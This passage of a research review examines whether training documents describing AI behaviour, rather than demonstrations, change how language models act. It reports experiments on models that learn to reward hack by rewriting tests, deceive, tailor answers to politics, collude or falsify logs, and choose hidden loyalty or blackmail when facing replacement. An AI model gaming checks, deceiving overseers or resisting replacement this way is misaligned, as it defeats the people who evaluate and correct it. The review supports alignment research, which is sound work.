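Cook and colleagues also trained the models in the reverse order, first on all the instructions and then on worked examples for only some of them. This is closer to what happens when a developer puts descriptions into pretraining and demonstrations into post-training. This order also worked, and reinforcement learning on the examples carried over to the undemonstrated functions faster than supervised fine-tuning did. On programming problems from Leetcode, however, training on the instructions first gave about the same result as training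 on the examples alone. The models had already learned similar problems in pretraining, which probably left less for the instructions to add.

Running a function is a stricter test than most descriptions of behavior would pose, because one arithmetic slip makes the answer wrong. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied conduct of concern to safety researchers, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. For each of 14 behaviors, they generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which evaluators observed the behavior in a model called PRISM-4. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these documents and report that this was enough to produce the behavior when a prompt told the model it was PRISM-4 but did not mention the behavior.

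This is far from GPT-3's 17%, but several things changed at once. The model had already been trained as an assistant, there were over a hundred times as many texts per behavior, and the texts were documents instead of single sentences. Some of the documents may also have contained demonstrations, since a report on an evaluation can quote the model's replies. The success rates that Sheshadri and colleagues chart were measured after further training to stop the models from confessing their behavior, and that training included chats in which the assistant displayed it. So the charted rates don't measure the effect of the documents alone.

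Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, reused Pangolin and Albatross and added a chatbot called Axolotl that uses words beginning with vowels. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each chatbot, then tested the opposite inference, from behavior to name. When the conversation already contained replies in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it contained none. GPT-4o could not identify the other two chatbots from their behavior, and GPT-4o mini could not reliably identify any of the three. Even with a much newer model, success with one description did not reliably predict success with another.

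A description can also have an effect that appears only once further training begins. Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. Half of the model's words began with vowels after four rounds if it had first learned the descriptions of Axolotl, and after seven if it had not. The researchers favor the explanation that the model infers from its own behavior that it must be Axolotl. But it called itself Axolotl most often after round two, and less often by round four, when the share of words beginning with vowels jumped. The descriptions had also taught the model to give shorter replies, and nobody knows how much that affected the result.

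*Taken out of context* found a stronger effect of the same kind using reinforcement learning. Two versions of LLaMA-7B were asked in English to write movie reviews as Pangolin. Each review received up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 more for being in German. After 500 training steps, the version previously trained on descriptions of Pangolin was answering in German 88% of the time. The other version, trained on the same data without those descriptions, never discovered the bonus. A description that rarely changes behavior by itself can still determine which behavior later training finds and strengthens.

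### Where the reasoning could take place

The model may read the name Pangolin, retrieve the fact about German, and apply it while producing the reply, all inside the computation that selects the next word. Imran and colleagues call this latent multi-hop reasoning. The gap between recall and action fits this account well, because a model could store a fact and still fail to retrieve it at the right moment. The poor result when the model had to combine two documents also fits, because combining them adds another retrieval.

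The model could also do this reasoning earlier, during training. Evans points out that a model trained on many related facts may find a compact way to store them, and that some of the reasoning takes place as it does so. On this account, training on hundreds of sentences about Pangolin would directly make German more likely after the name, and the model would have nothing left to work out later. Imran and colleagues describe a related possibility, in which training stores a name and its description so close together that activating one activates the other. To distinguish this from multi-hop reasoning, they suggest asking the model which chatbot would *not* have written a reply. A model that reasons in steps should be able to answer, but simple association would not be enough.

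In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also argue for association. They claim that models learn to link concepts whether or not one causes the other, and that this explains both the correct and the false conclusions models draw from new facts. They demonstrate the mechanism in a single-layer transformer, which is far simpler than any model in use. If it applies to larger models, documents that keep mentioning phishing and refusal together could also lead a model to refuse a harmless question about phishing.

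The most concrete proposal comes from Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, by training a small add-on called a LoRA adapter in just one layer. Although an adapter can respond differently to every word, this one pushed the model's internal activations in almost exactly the same direction on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. This kind of fixed push is called a steering vector. When they replaced the adapter with only this vector, much of the out-of-context behavior remained. Vectors they trained from scratch worked at least as well as the adapters.

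They propose that the model already internally represents a concept such as caution, and that fine-tuning only strengthens that representation. In the model they trained to make safe choices, the words most closely associated with the vector included "cautious" and "lowering".

This covers fewer cases than the paper's title might suggest. In one task, the model trained on risky or safe choices and then had to say which kind of decision-maker it was. In two others, the training text used only a code name for a city or a mathematical function, and the model had to identify the city from distances and directions or the function from its outputs. Here Wang and colleagues added the same vector wherever the code name appeared and nowhere else. A fourth task, in which the model took risks only after a trigger phrase, isn't evidence for or against the explanation, because the model failed the out-of-context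 test with the adapter too. All four tasks go from examples to a statement about them, whereas Pangolin goes from a description to a behavior.

A constant push toward German would be enough to imitate Pangolin, who answers every question in German. A constant push toward refusing would make the model refuse everything, but a fixed vector can have effects that depend on the prompt. On the trigger task, a fixed vector learned to produce risky choices only when the trigger was present, at least for prompts like those in training. Wang and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the vector works by making the model attend to the trigger. A vector that made a model attend more to signs of harm could similarly produce refusals that depend on the request.

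### The phishing description

None of these experiments involved refusing a harmful request, so applying their results to the declarative document about phishing is an inference. Three hundred copies of that document would probably teach a model to recite it and little else. Three hundred different texts would have a better chance of teaching it to refuse, especially if many of them put the request before the refusal, as happens when a deployed assistant refuses a user. Quokka's high score suggests that quoting the refusal would also help, although that would make the text close to a demonstration.

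The link between name and behavior is weaker than in most of the experiments. Dell's prompt contains his request and a marker for the assistant's turn, but not the phrase "AI systems". The model has to supply the fact that the assistant is an AI system, much as it had to supply the fact that Latent's assistant was Pangolin. This should be a far easier step, since post-training data contain that fact many times. The story about Corva has a bigger problem, because nothing in Dell's prompt points to her. But a shared name may not be essential. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that assistants can pick up traits from story characters who only resemble them.

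Refusing also differs from what the seven chatbots do, because each of them treats every input the same way, while an assistant should refuse some requests and answer the rest. Dell asks for an email "that gets customers to type in their password" and doesn't call it phishing, so the model has to recognize the request as phishing before it can apply the description. Cook and colleagues' functions included if-then conditions, and the results show that a model can learn a conditional rule from its statement alone, though with far from perfect accuracy.

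The description is more likely to lead to refusals because today's assistants are much more capable than GPT-3, and any model that has seen a few refusals can easily write one. If the description failed, the most likely reason would be that the model knew the rule but didn't use it. A developer would have to send the model Dell's request to find this out, because the model would still answer correctly if asked how AI systems respond to phishing requests.

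## What happens when descriptions and demonstrations are trained together?

A developer who adds descriptions to a model's training text will almost always train it on demonstrations too, because post-training depends on them. When the two conflict, models have mostly followed the demonstrations. In a small test from 2023 and a much larger one from 2026, a few examples of a behavior had more effect than many statements about it. When descriptions and demonstrations agree, the descriptions can speed up learning from examples and extend it to cases the examples leave out, though the benefit varies widely between models.

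### Refusals in chats, permission in statements

Meinke and Evans fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat, an open assistant model from Meta, on chats and statements that partly conflicted. In the chats, users asked about problems with a body part or an object. The assistant refused to help with body parts, such as an infected ear, but gave advice about objects, such as a broken chair. There were 16 body parts and 16 objects, and in each run Meinke and Evans randomly left four of each out of the chats. They wrote statements about how AI assistants respond to questions about these eight items, describing advice for two items in each category and refusal for the other two. A model could therefore learn from the chats that the assistant refuses medical questions, and from the statements that it answers questions about hips.

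GPT-4 wrote 200 phrasings of each statement, since varied wording had helped in the Pangolin experiments. Meinke and Evans then compared models trained on three datasets. D contained only the 24 remaining chats. D+US added the statements about the eight missing items, called "unrealized" because no chat shows the assistant acting on them. D+US+RS also included 200 "realized" statements, which correctly described how the assistant treats items that do appear in the chats. These were meant to show the model that such statements reliably describe the assistant's behavior.

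The models trained on D learned the pattern well. They chose the right opening for 95% of the missing items, and the median probability they gave to "Sure" was 89% for objects and 1% for body parts.

To measure what the statements added, Meinke and Evans used the log-ratio of "Sure" to "Sorry" given earlier. For an item $x$ and a model $M$ trained with statements, the direction-adjusted effect is

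$$\text{DAE} = s_x \left( \log \frac{p_M(\text{"Sure"} \mid x)}{p_M(\text{"Sorry"} \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_D(\text{"Sure"} \mid x)}{p_D(\text{"Sorry"} \mid x)} \right),$$

where $s_x$ is $+1$ if the statements call for advice on that item and $-1$ if they call for refusal. Suppose the statements call for advice on hips, and "Sure" has a probability of 1% in the model trained on D and 2% in the model trained on D+US, with "Sorry" taking the rest. The log-ratio goes from −4.6 to −3.9, an effect of 0.7. A positive value always means that the model moved in the direction of the statements.

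Averaged over 20 runs, the effect was 0.58 ± 0.36 nats for D+US and 0.42 ± 0.36 nats for D+US+RS, with 95% confidence intervals. A nat is one unit on the natural logarithm scale. The realized statements did not help here, and the intervals overlap too much to conclude that they did harm.

Meinke and Evans equate 0.58 nats with a move from a 1% to a 3% chance of answering "Sure", but this is too generous. Adding 0.58 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by $e^{0.58}$, or about 1.79:

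$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 1.79 \approx 0.018, \qquad \frac{0.018}{1 + 0.018} \approx 1.8\%.$$

Raising the rate of answering from 1% to 3% would take a shift of 1.12 nats. The top of the confidence interval, 0.94 nats, would raise it to only 2.5%. The correction strengthens the paper's conclusion that the effect had little practical importance, since a model that refused 99 of 100 medical questions would still refuse about 98.

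The average also includes four sets of statements, out of eight, that agreed with the chats, for instance by saying that the assistant refuses questions about knees. Meinke and Evans do not report the effect separately for the four sets that disagreed, so it could be somewhat above or below 0.58 for those.

### Bigger models and matching words

In a second task, Meinke and Evans trained GPT-3 models with 330 million to 175 billion parameters to write short profiles of teachers. In half the runs, 80% of the teachers from European countries in the examples were men and 80% of those from African countries were women. In the other half, the proportions were reversed. The researchers also added statements that nearly all the teachers in a country missing from the examples, such as Italy, were women.

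The obvious objection to a positive result is that the model could be matching words. If "Italy" and "female" often occur together in training, "female" may become more likely after "Italy" without the model using what the sentence means. Meinke and Evans wrote about half of the statements in the negative ("scarcely any male teachers") to balance the words, then tried several changes that made matching harder. These are the effects in nats, with unrealized statements only:

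| Test | Ada (smallest) | Babbage | Curie | Davinci (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements and prompt name the country | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Prompt names the capital city instead | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Statements name only cities, prompt names the country | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Statements use "men" and "women", profiles "male" and "female" | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

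The effects shrank but stayed positive, so matching words can't explain all of them. A looser kind of association is still possible, since a model already connects Rome with Italy and "women" with "female". In another version, the profiles gave the teacher's name first, so Llama-2 7B had to choose a woman's name before it reached the word "female". The effect for that model fell from 1.46 with the original order to 0.87.

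Model size made little difference. Davinci has about 500 times as many parameters as Ada, but its effect in the first row is less than twice as large. The effect was much larger in Llama-2 7B (1.46 nats) than in Davinci, but only 0.99 nats in the larger Llama-2 13B. Training details may have mattered more than size, since Meinke and Evans trained the GPT-3 models through OpenAI's service and the Llama models on their own hardware. An effect of 0.52 nats would raise a 20% chance of a female teacher to about 30%, and 1.46 nats would raise it to about 52%. A model that followed the statements would put the chance at roughly 90%.

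A third task used weather reports. Statements that November or December was sunny or rainy had an effect of 0.34 nats. In a version where the weather alternated between even and odd years, the statements had no effect (−0.01, plus or minus 0.22, over four runs). Meinke and Evans do not explain that failure.

### A larger test of conflict

These experiments used little data and models that are now old. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested conflict in models with up to 110 billion parameters. In their invented trading world, the model is a dispatcher who picks one of five ships for a route. A dispatcher can choose the cheapest ship or follow a charter of seven rules, which often requires a more expensive one.

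The base model first learned from documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, or about dispatchers who maximize profit, mixed with ordinary text. It then had general training in following instructions. Finally, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned it on 8,192 example choices in which the charter and profit always favored the same ship, so the examples taught the task without showing which motive was behind the choices.

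With 190 million tokens of documents, the 110-billion-parameter model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed whichever motive its documents described. In new cases where the two motives favored different ships, it chose the charter's ship 90% of the time after charter documents and the most profitable ship 92% of the time after profit documents. So descriptions can have a large effect when the demonstrations leave a question open.

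Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with choices that went against the documents. The model trained on charter documents now chose the charter's ship only 13% of the time, and the model trained on profit documents chose the most profitable ship 46% of the time. The opposing examples totaled 45,000 tokens according to one passage and 80,000 according to another, so the documents were about 2,400 to 4,200 times as long. The result also held in two smaller models. Changing the examples affected behavior more than greatly changing the number of documents did.

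But this test put the documents at a disadvantage. The other 98% of the examples were as consistent with seeking profit as with following the charter. A model that always picked the cheapest ship would get every example right, while one that followed the charter would get 2% wrong, and nothing in fine-tuning would make up for those errors. The examples also came last and had the same format as the test. A run that ended with 80,000 tokens of profit-seeking *documents* would show how much of the reversal was due to timing. Meinke and Evans avoided the timing problem by training on both kinds of text at once, and the demonstrations still had the stronger effect, though these also resembled the test.

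By default, the charter documents combined descriptions with many worked cases of models applying the rules. So in this experiment, a few late demonstrations overrode a mixture of descriptions and earlier demonstrations.

The reversal did not show up in conversation. The charter-trained models knew the rules, endorsed them, and said they preferred rules to profit at about the same rates whether or not they had also been trained on the opposing examples. But as the required ship became more expensive, the model trained without opposing examples kept following the charter, while the model trained with them followed it much less often.

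The equivalent experiment for phishing would train a model on many documents that describe AI systems as refusing to write fake bank emails, then fine-tune it on chats that are unrelated except for a few in which the assistant writes one. Post-training sets usually contain refusals, so the demonstrations would normally match the descriptions. The result still suggests that mistakes in those sets are a risk, since a few bad examples could matter more than many good documents.

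### When both point the same way

Imran and colleagues tested a case where descriptions and demonstrations agree, using Axolotl, the chatbot that uses words beginning with vowels. They made the demonstrations by having a language model answer 1,000 questions under an instruction to use such words. They scored each answer by its share of words beginning with vowels and sorted the answers into seven groups, from 30–40% up to 90–100%. Each round of training used the 50 longest answers from the next group. The answers never included the name Axolotl, so the model being trained had to connect the behavior with the description by itself.

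The model trained on the description reached the 50% level after four rounds, or 200 demonstrations. In the fourth round, 60–70% of the words began with vowels. The control model needed both more demonstrations and stronger ones. It took all seven rounds, or 350 demonstrations, and in the last round almost every word began with a vowel.

The first model had also trained on 900 questions and answers about Axolotl and two other chatbots, while the control model received nothing in their place. Some of the gain could therefore come from the extra fine-tuning, or from the shorter replies that it taught. A control trained on the same number of descriptions of unrelated chatbots would have ruled this out. The test also covered only one behavior, because the other two chatbots' habits can't be strengthened gradually. The descriptions made no significant difference to GPT-4o mini.

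A developer may care more about situations that the demonstrations leave out. Suppose documents describe AI systems refusing both phishing and stalking, but the fine-tuning examples only show refusals of phishing. Baines and colleagues ran a version of this test with the seven charter rules. Their documents covered all seven, while the fine-tuning examples, which now consistently favored the charter, could be answered correctly using only five. The models followed those five rules almost perfectly whether or not they had trained on the charter documents. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B, so even the better model still broke them nearly half the time.

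Baines and colleagues then replaced the documents that demonstrated the two rules with the same number of tokens of description. This is close to a direct comparison, since neither kind of text was in chat format. The benefit fell "by a factor of 0.73" for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 for Gemma. If this means the gains were multiplied by those numbers, GLM-4.5-Air kept about 25 of its 34 points and Gemma about 4 of its 11. If it means the gains shrank by 73% and 35%, they kept about 9 and 7. On either reading, replacing demonstrations with description made the documents less useful, though description alone still had some effect.

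Descriptions can also correct a bias in the demonstrations. Cook and colleagues taught GPT-4o three invented ciphers, in which a number sets how far to shift each letter of the alphabet. Their examples used some shifts far more often than others, as examples on the web do. A model trained only on these examples did worse when the shift changed. A model trained first on other programs and their results, and then on the ciphers' code instead of the examples, was more consistent across shifts. The code covered every shift, and the examples gave practice in carrying it out. Training on both gave the best performance.

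A similar mix might help with refusals if most demonstrations involve phishing or weapons but a description states the general reason for refusing. The analogy is loose because harmfulness is often a matter of judgment, whereas a cipher has one correct output for each input.

The benefit of a description may also depend on the training method that follows. Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment with ambiguous choices on Gemma 4 26B, replacing fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices. Charter documents raised charter-following by 34% with fine-tuning but only 8% with reinforcement learning when the model answered without writing out its reasoning. When it wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the most profitable ship anyway. In the Pangolin experiment, by contrast, a description helped reinforcement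 learning find a hidden bonus for answering in German, but that reward favored the described behavior, while the reward in this experiment was the same for either motive.

### From examples to a description

Demonstrations can also affect how a model describes its own behavior. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned only on examples of a behavior could describe that behavior, although no training text described it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of the tests on open models.

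One model learned to prefer a risky gamble to a smaller, certain reward. A second learned to write code with security flaws. A third learned to play a game in which it steers the user into saying a secret word, such as "ring", without saying the word itself. Bozoukov and colleagues then asked the first model whether it preferred risk or safety, the second whether it wrote secure or insecure code, and the third which word it was steering the user toward.

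The risk-taking model described itself correctly every time, and the coding model did so in 82% to 85% of its answers, depending on how much of the model Bozoukov and colleagues trained. The game-playing models did so in 56% to 72%. Many of the questions had one-word answers and only two plausible options, so a model could be right by luck. When the researchers added the steering vector for risk to a model and asked about code, or the reverse, it gave the answer that counted as self-aware 10% to 22% of the time. This roughly indicates how often such answers occur without the relevant training.

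The formula given earlier for one small training step predicts some influence in this direction, because the product of the two gradients is the same in either order. To a first approximation, a step on the refusal therefore raises the log-probability of the description as much as a step on the description raises that of the refusal. The results differ partly because the starting probabilities differ. If "risk" and "safety" are about equally likely answers, a small push is enough to change the model's choice. A model that refuses medical questions 99% of the time must move by 4.6 nats to become as likely to answer as to refuse, and Meinke and Evans's statements moved it by 0.58.

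The steering vectors from the last section suggest a more specific explanation, since a single vector could produce both risky choices and a risky self-description. Bozoukov and colleagues extended this result to the code and the game, where a single vector again recovered most or all of the self-description. However, the vectors for risk and insecure code had almost nothing in common. The models seem to have learned something specific to each topic, and they showed no sign of a general ability to observe themselves.

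Refusing only harmful requests is a conditional behavior, and the evidence that models can describe their own behavior is weaker when that behavior is conditional. Betley and colleagues also reported that models trained to take risks only after a trigger phrase could tell that they had such a trigger, but Wang and colleagues could not reproduce this result.

Demonstrations don't always change what a model says about itself. Baines and colleagues' charter-trained model still endorsed the charter after the opposing examples had changed its choices. Bozoukov and colleagues' models had not first been trained on documents describing their preferences, which may be why their answers followed their behavior more closely. Training on descriptions could therefore make self-reports less informative by teaching the model an answer that doesn't depend on how it acts.

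### Descriptions inside a prompt

A prompt can also contain both a description and demonstrations, in which case one can calculate how many demonstrations the description is worth. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) does this for a simple prediction task with $d$ unknown numbers. Each demonstration is a noisy measurement that depends on those numbers. A description gives an estimate of all of them, with a precision $c$ that is higher when the estimate is closer to the true values.

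If little else is known, the best possible prediction from the description alone has an expected error of $d/c$. The best prediction from $t$ demonstrations has an error of $d/(t-d-1)$. The two are equal when

$$t = c + d + 1.$$

If the description is certain to be about the right task, then with five unknown numbers and a precision of 100, it is worth about 106 demonstrations. If one description in ten is about a different task, a description without demonstrations is worth only about 4.7 demonstrations, and greater precision barely raises that value, because nothing in the prompt indicates whether to trust the description. Demonstrations supply that evidence, so after 100 of them, the same description is worth another 83.5 demonstrations.

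Nguyen and colleagues also had language models estimate an average from a few sample values and a description about as informative as 36 samples. An ideal predictor gets a benefit equal to 34.6 samples from the description. The five models tested without written reasoning each got less than a third of that benefit. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B got about the full benefit.

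These exchange rates don't apply to training data. In a prompt, the description is next to the question, so the model doesn't have to retrieve it. A model that learned the description in training may be able to recite it but still not use it, as happened with Pangolin. It also usually has to act on what it learned without first writing it out. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, models made poor use of a description when they answered without reasoning, even though it was in the prompt.

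The value of a demonstration is also easier to define in a prompt than in training. In Nguyen and colleagues' task, each demonstration is a measurement with a known amount of noise, so the information it provides can be calculated. In training, a demonstration's effect depends on the step size, the number of repetitions, the order of the data and what the model already does.

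## Do documents about AI systems change how a model behaves?

Documents about AI systems can change how a model behaves, even when they contain no examples of the behavior. The changes are large on tests that closely resemble the documents, but small or inconsistent in ordinary conversations and multi-step tasks. Almost all of the evidence concerns conduct such as cheating, deception and resisting human control. None of the three main experiments reports how often a model refuses harmful requests.

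### Documents about cheating

In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained base models on documents about reward hacking (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). A model reward hacks when it earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by rewriting a program's tests so that they always pass.

The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a positive set of documents, in which Claude follows the user's intent and never reward hacks, and a negative set, in which it reward hacks whenever it can. Both sets discuss reward hacking as a concept but contain no demonstrations of it.

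Comparing models trained on two opposed sets helps isolate the effect of what the documents claim. Both sets use words related to reward hacking about equally often, and both models get extra training on short texts, so neither the topic nor the extra training alone can explain a difference between the models. The negative set was larger, at 149.9 million tokens against 92.3 million, but most of the change in behavior came within the first 59 million tokens, less than one pass through either set.

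However, the sets differed in more than how they described Claude's character. The positive documents describe Anthropic's training environments as completely secure against reward hacking, and the negative ones describe them as vulnerable. A model could start cheating because it learned that cheating works, whether or not it also learned that Claude tends to cheat.

Hu and colleagues then gave the models tasks that tempt them to cheat. One request asks for a highly persuasive phone review, and the model counts as reward hacking if it exaggerates the phone's features or plays down reported faults. Some criteria were vaguer, such as whether an answer used pretentious language, so even an honest model would sometimes meet them. The models first wrote out their reasoning on a scratchpad, which the prompt described as hidden from oversight. These are the results for the largest model in one series,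 XL, and for a separate base model called Haiku:

| Measure | Before the documents | After positive documents | After negative documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, XL | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Reward hacking, Haiku | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Reasoning about maximizing reward, XL | 0.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| Reasoning about maximizing reward, Haiku | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.5% |

The negative documents nearly doubled reward hacking, and the positive ones cut it by just over a quarter. The results were different in two other models. The positive documents didn't reduce reward hacking in the smallest model, S, which often gave off-topic answers anyway, and the negative documents didn't increase it in a larger model, L. Hu and colleagues have no explanation for the result in L.

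The positive documents also made the models reason *more* about maximizing reward. Hu and colleagues attribute this to one of the facts the documents were based on, that following the user's intent is the most efficient way to maximize reward. Evidently, a description that rejects a behavior can still lead a model to reason about it.

### What later training removed

Haiku next went through light reinforcement learning that rewarded answers only for correct formatting. The effects of the documents persisted afterward and appeared in other tasks. The model trained on negative documents was more deceptive and more inclined to tailor its answers to users' politics. It also tried to overwrite the tests for a Python program in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model trained on no documents. The positive documents reduced this political tailoring but not deception.

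Hu and colleagues also tried more realistic post-training, using either supervised fine-tuning on conversations or reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless replies. Both methods eliminated the increase in overwritten tests and nearly all of the increase in deception. Milder effects lasted longer. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on positive documents still reward hacked less than the one trained on none, but supervised fine-tuning erased that benefit.

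The researchers' explanation is that supervised fine-tuning trains the model on replies from outside, while reinforcement learning trains it on replies it writes itself. That fits the earlier evidence that demonstrations outweigh descriptions when the two conflict. A company would normally use both methods in sequence, so even less of the effect might survive in a finished assistant.

Another test gave a result like that of the Pangolin experiment, in which a description determined what reinforcement learning found. Supervised training on helpful conversations had left little sign of the negative documents in the model's behavior. Hu and colleagues then rewarded both honest solutions and reward hacks. Every model began to hack more, but the one trained on the negative documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others, so the documents still influenced what it learned.

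Models trained on the documents were also less capable, earning lower final scores in reinforcement learning and writing fewer correct Python functions. Hu and colleagues point out that they trained the models on a large block of documents about one subject at the very end, which makes the facts far more prominent than they would be in ordinary pretraining text.

### Training from scratch on good and bad examples

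Tice and colleagues included their documents in pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For some of the models, the documents about AI systems made up about 1% of the text at both stages.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 questions from texts on AI safety. It drew 2,671 of them from articles, essays and podcasts, and 1,503 from a textbook. Each question has one aligned and one misaligned option, and the model being tested answers with a single letter. In one question, the model is designing its successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or make it look well behaved while secretly loyal to the model's own values.

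For each article question, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation makes the aligned choice, and about as many in which it makes the misaligned one. The models received the question and both options, with instructions to paraphrase the options. Tice and colleagues made no documents for the textbook questions, so these questions test whether the effect extends to new situations.

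This is how often the base models picked the misaligned option:

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Negative documents throughout | 51% | 40% |
| Positive documents throughout | 9% | 6% |
| Negative documents in midtraining only | 67% | 60% |
| Positive documents in midtraining only | 6% | 4% |
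| Negative documents in a short final stage | 74% | 68% |
| Positive documents in a short final stage | 1% | 1% |

The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions is the most impressive result, since no document matched those questions. The models must have learned something more general than the answers to 2,671 questions.

The starting point of 45% is harder to interpret. Each question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest habit of favoring one position. Its score could partly reflect that habit, and a rise to 51% could mean only that the model had moved closer to guessing. This can't explain the 74% after late negative documents, so negative descriptions have an effect of their own when they come near the end of training.

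Removing text about AI also helped, though the filter was crude. It discarded any document that mentioned terms such as OpenAI, large language models or a villain like HAL 9000, which removed about 9% of the pretraining text. Much of that text was neutral. The drop from 45% to 31% therefore shows that AI-related text as a whole made the model choose worse, but not whether stories of evil machines were the cause. Filtering added little when the positive documents were also included.

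The midtraining and final-stage versions used about 500 million tokens of documents, less than a tenth as many as the other models, but changed the base models' answers more. This advantage didn't last through post-training. With no system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation), the final-stage model went from 1% back up to 15%, while the model trained on positive documents throughout went only from 9% to 13%.

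### After post-training

All the models received the same post-training, with more than two million example conversations followed by preference tuning. Tice and colleagues then tested them with the system prompt "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant." The model trained with positive documents throughout chose the misaligned option on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. On the textbook questions, the rates were 7% and 31%.

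A developer could get similar scores without such documents. With the same system prompt, two open models of about the same size, OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B, chose the misaligned option 8% and 13% of the time. They had different pretraining and more thorough post-training, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that the 25-point advantage may depend on comparing against models with weak post-training. Geodesic Research, where Tice and two of his coauthors work, has since acknowledged that the method is not a complete solution once a model goes through the kind of post-training that companies give their products.

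Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python code. All of the models kept roughly the same misalignment rates they had after post-training. In the refusal-dialogue experiments, harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals, but less so in models that had the dialogues in their pretraining data. Because fine-tuning didn't weaken the models' behavior here, this test can't show whether documents protect a behavior that fine-tuning would otherwise weaken.

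In a harsher test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations. All of the models began to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The positive documents did not consistently protect against this, so later demonstrations again overrode earlier descriptions.

Average scores on seven ability benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when positive documents were included throughout training, and to 47% when they were included only late in training. Some benchmarks fell further. For example, accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 85% to 74% with documents throughout, and to 83% with late documents. Each full training run cost about $35,000, and Tice and colleagues ran each condition once, so nobody knows how much of the variation in these scores, or in the misalignment rates, is due to chance.

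### A larger model and more realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reused the midtraining documents from this work on a stronger model, a pretrained model the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 positive documents (about 340 million tokens) and a second on the same number of negative documents. A third copy skipped this step.

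All three models then learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar problems with checkable answers. None received safety training, because it could have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents. The three models ended up about equally capable.

On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the model trained on positive documents did best and the one trained on negative documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models chose the aligned option much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had, which left less room for improvement.

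The order did not hold in the seven chat tests OpenAI used, which included compliance with its published rules for model behavior, deception in situations adapted from real ChatGPT conversations, and a scenario in which an AI facing replacement could blackmail someone. The models trained on positive and negative documents scored about the same on five of the tests. The models with positive documents did better on the blackmail test, while those with negative documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, which poses difficult tradeoffs in fields such as health, education and law.

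The three models did not rank consistently on agentic tests, in which a model takes actions as well as answering. These tests covered secret rule-breaking and included programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. The model with positive documents was the best at not colluding with other AI agents and not falsifying logs, but the worst at a task that involved checking a long document. Averaged over all the agentic tests, the models did not differ significantly.

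Several differences could explain the contrast with Tice and colleagues' results. OpenAI's model was more capable, had different post-training, and wrote out its reasoning before every answer. The documents still had some effect on its answers to the original questions, but little on what it did in less familiar situations.

### Does the topic matter more than the example?

On every chat test, models trained on either set of documents were at least as aligned as the model trained on neither. OpenAI tentatively suggests that documents about misaligned AI, whatever the AI in them does, may make the concept of alignment failure more prominent to the model. The model might then learn good behavior from fewer examples during reinforcement learning.

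We can check this idea against Tice and colleagues' results by separating two effects. Let $m_+$ and $m_-$ be the rates of misaligned choices after positive and negative documents, and $m_0$ the rate with no added documents. Then

$$G = m_- - m_+, \qquad S = \frac{m_+ + m_-}{2} - m_0.$$

The gap $G$ is the difference in effect between documents where the AI behaves badly and documents where it behaves well. The shift $S$ is the effect the two sets share. If only salience matters, $G$ should be close to zero and $S$ negative. If the model copies good and bad behavior equally from the AI it read about, $G$ should be large and $S$ close to zero.

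For the article questions after post-training, with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, $m_0$ is 33.5%. The other values, in percentage points for $G$ and $S$, are:

| When the documents were added | $m_+$ | $m_-$ | $G$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9.3% | 20.9% | 11.6 | −18.4 |
| Midtraining only | 13.8% | 42.3% | 28.5 | −5.5 |
| Short final stage | 9.4% | 42.6% | 33.2 | −7.5 |

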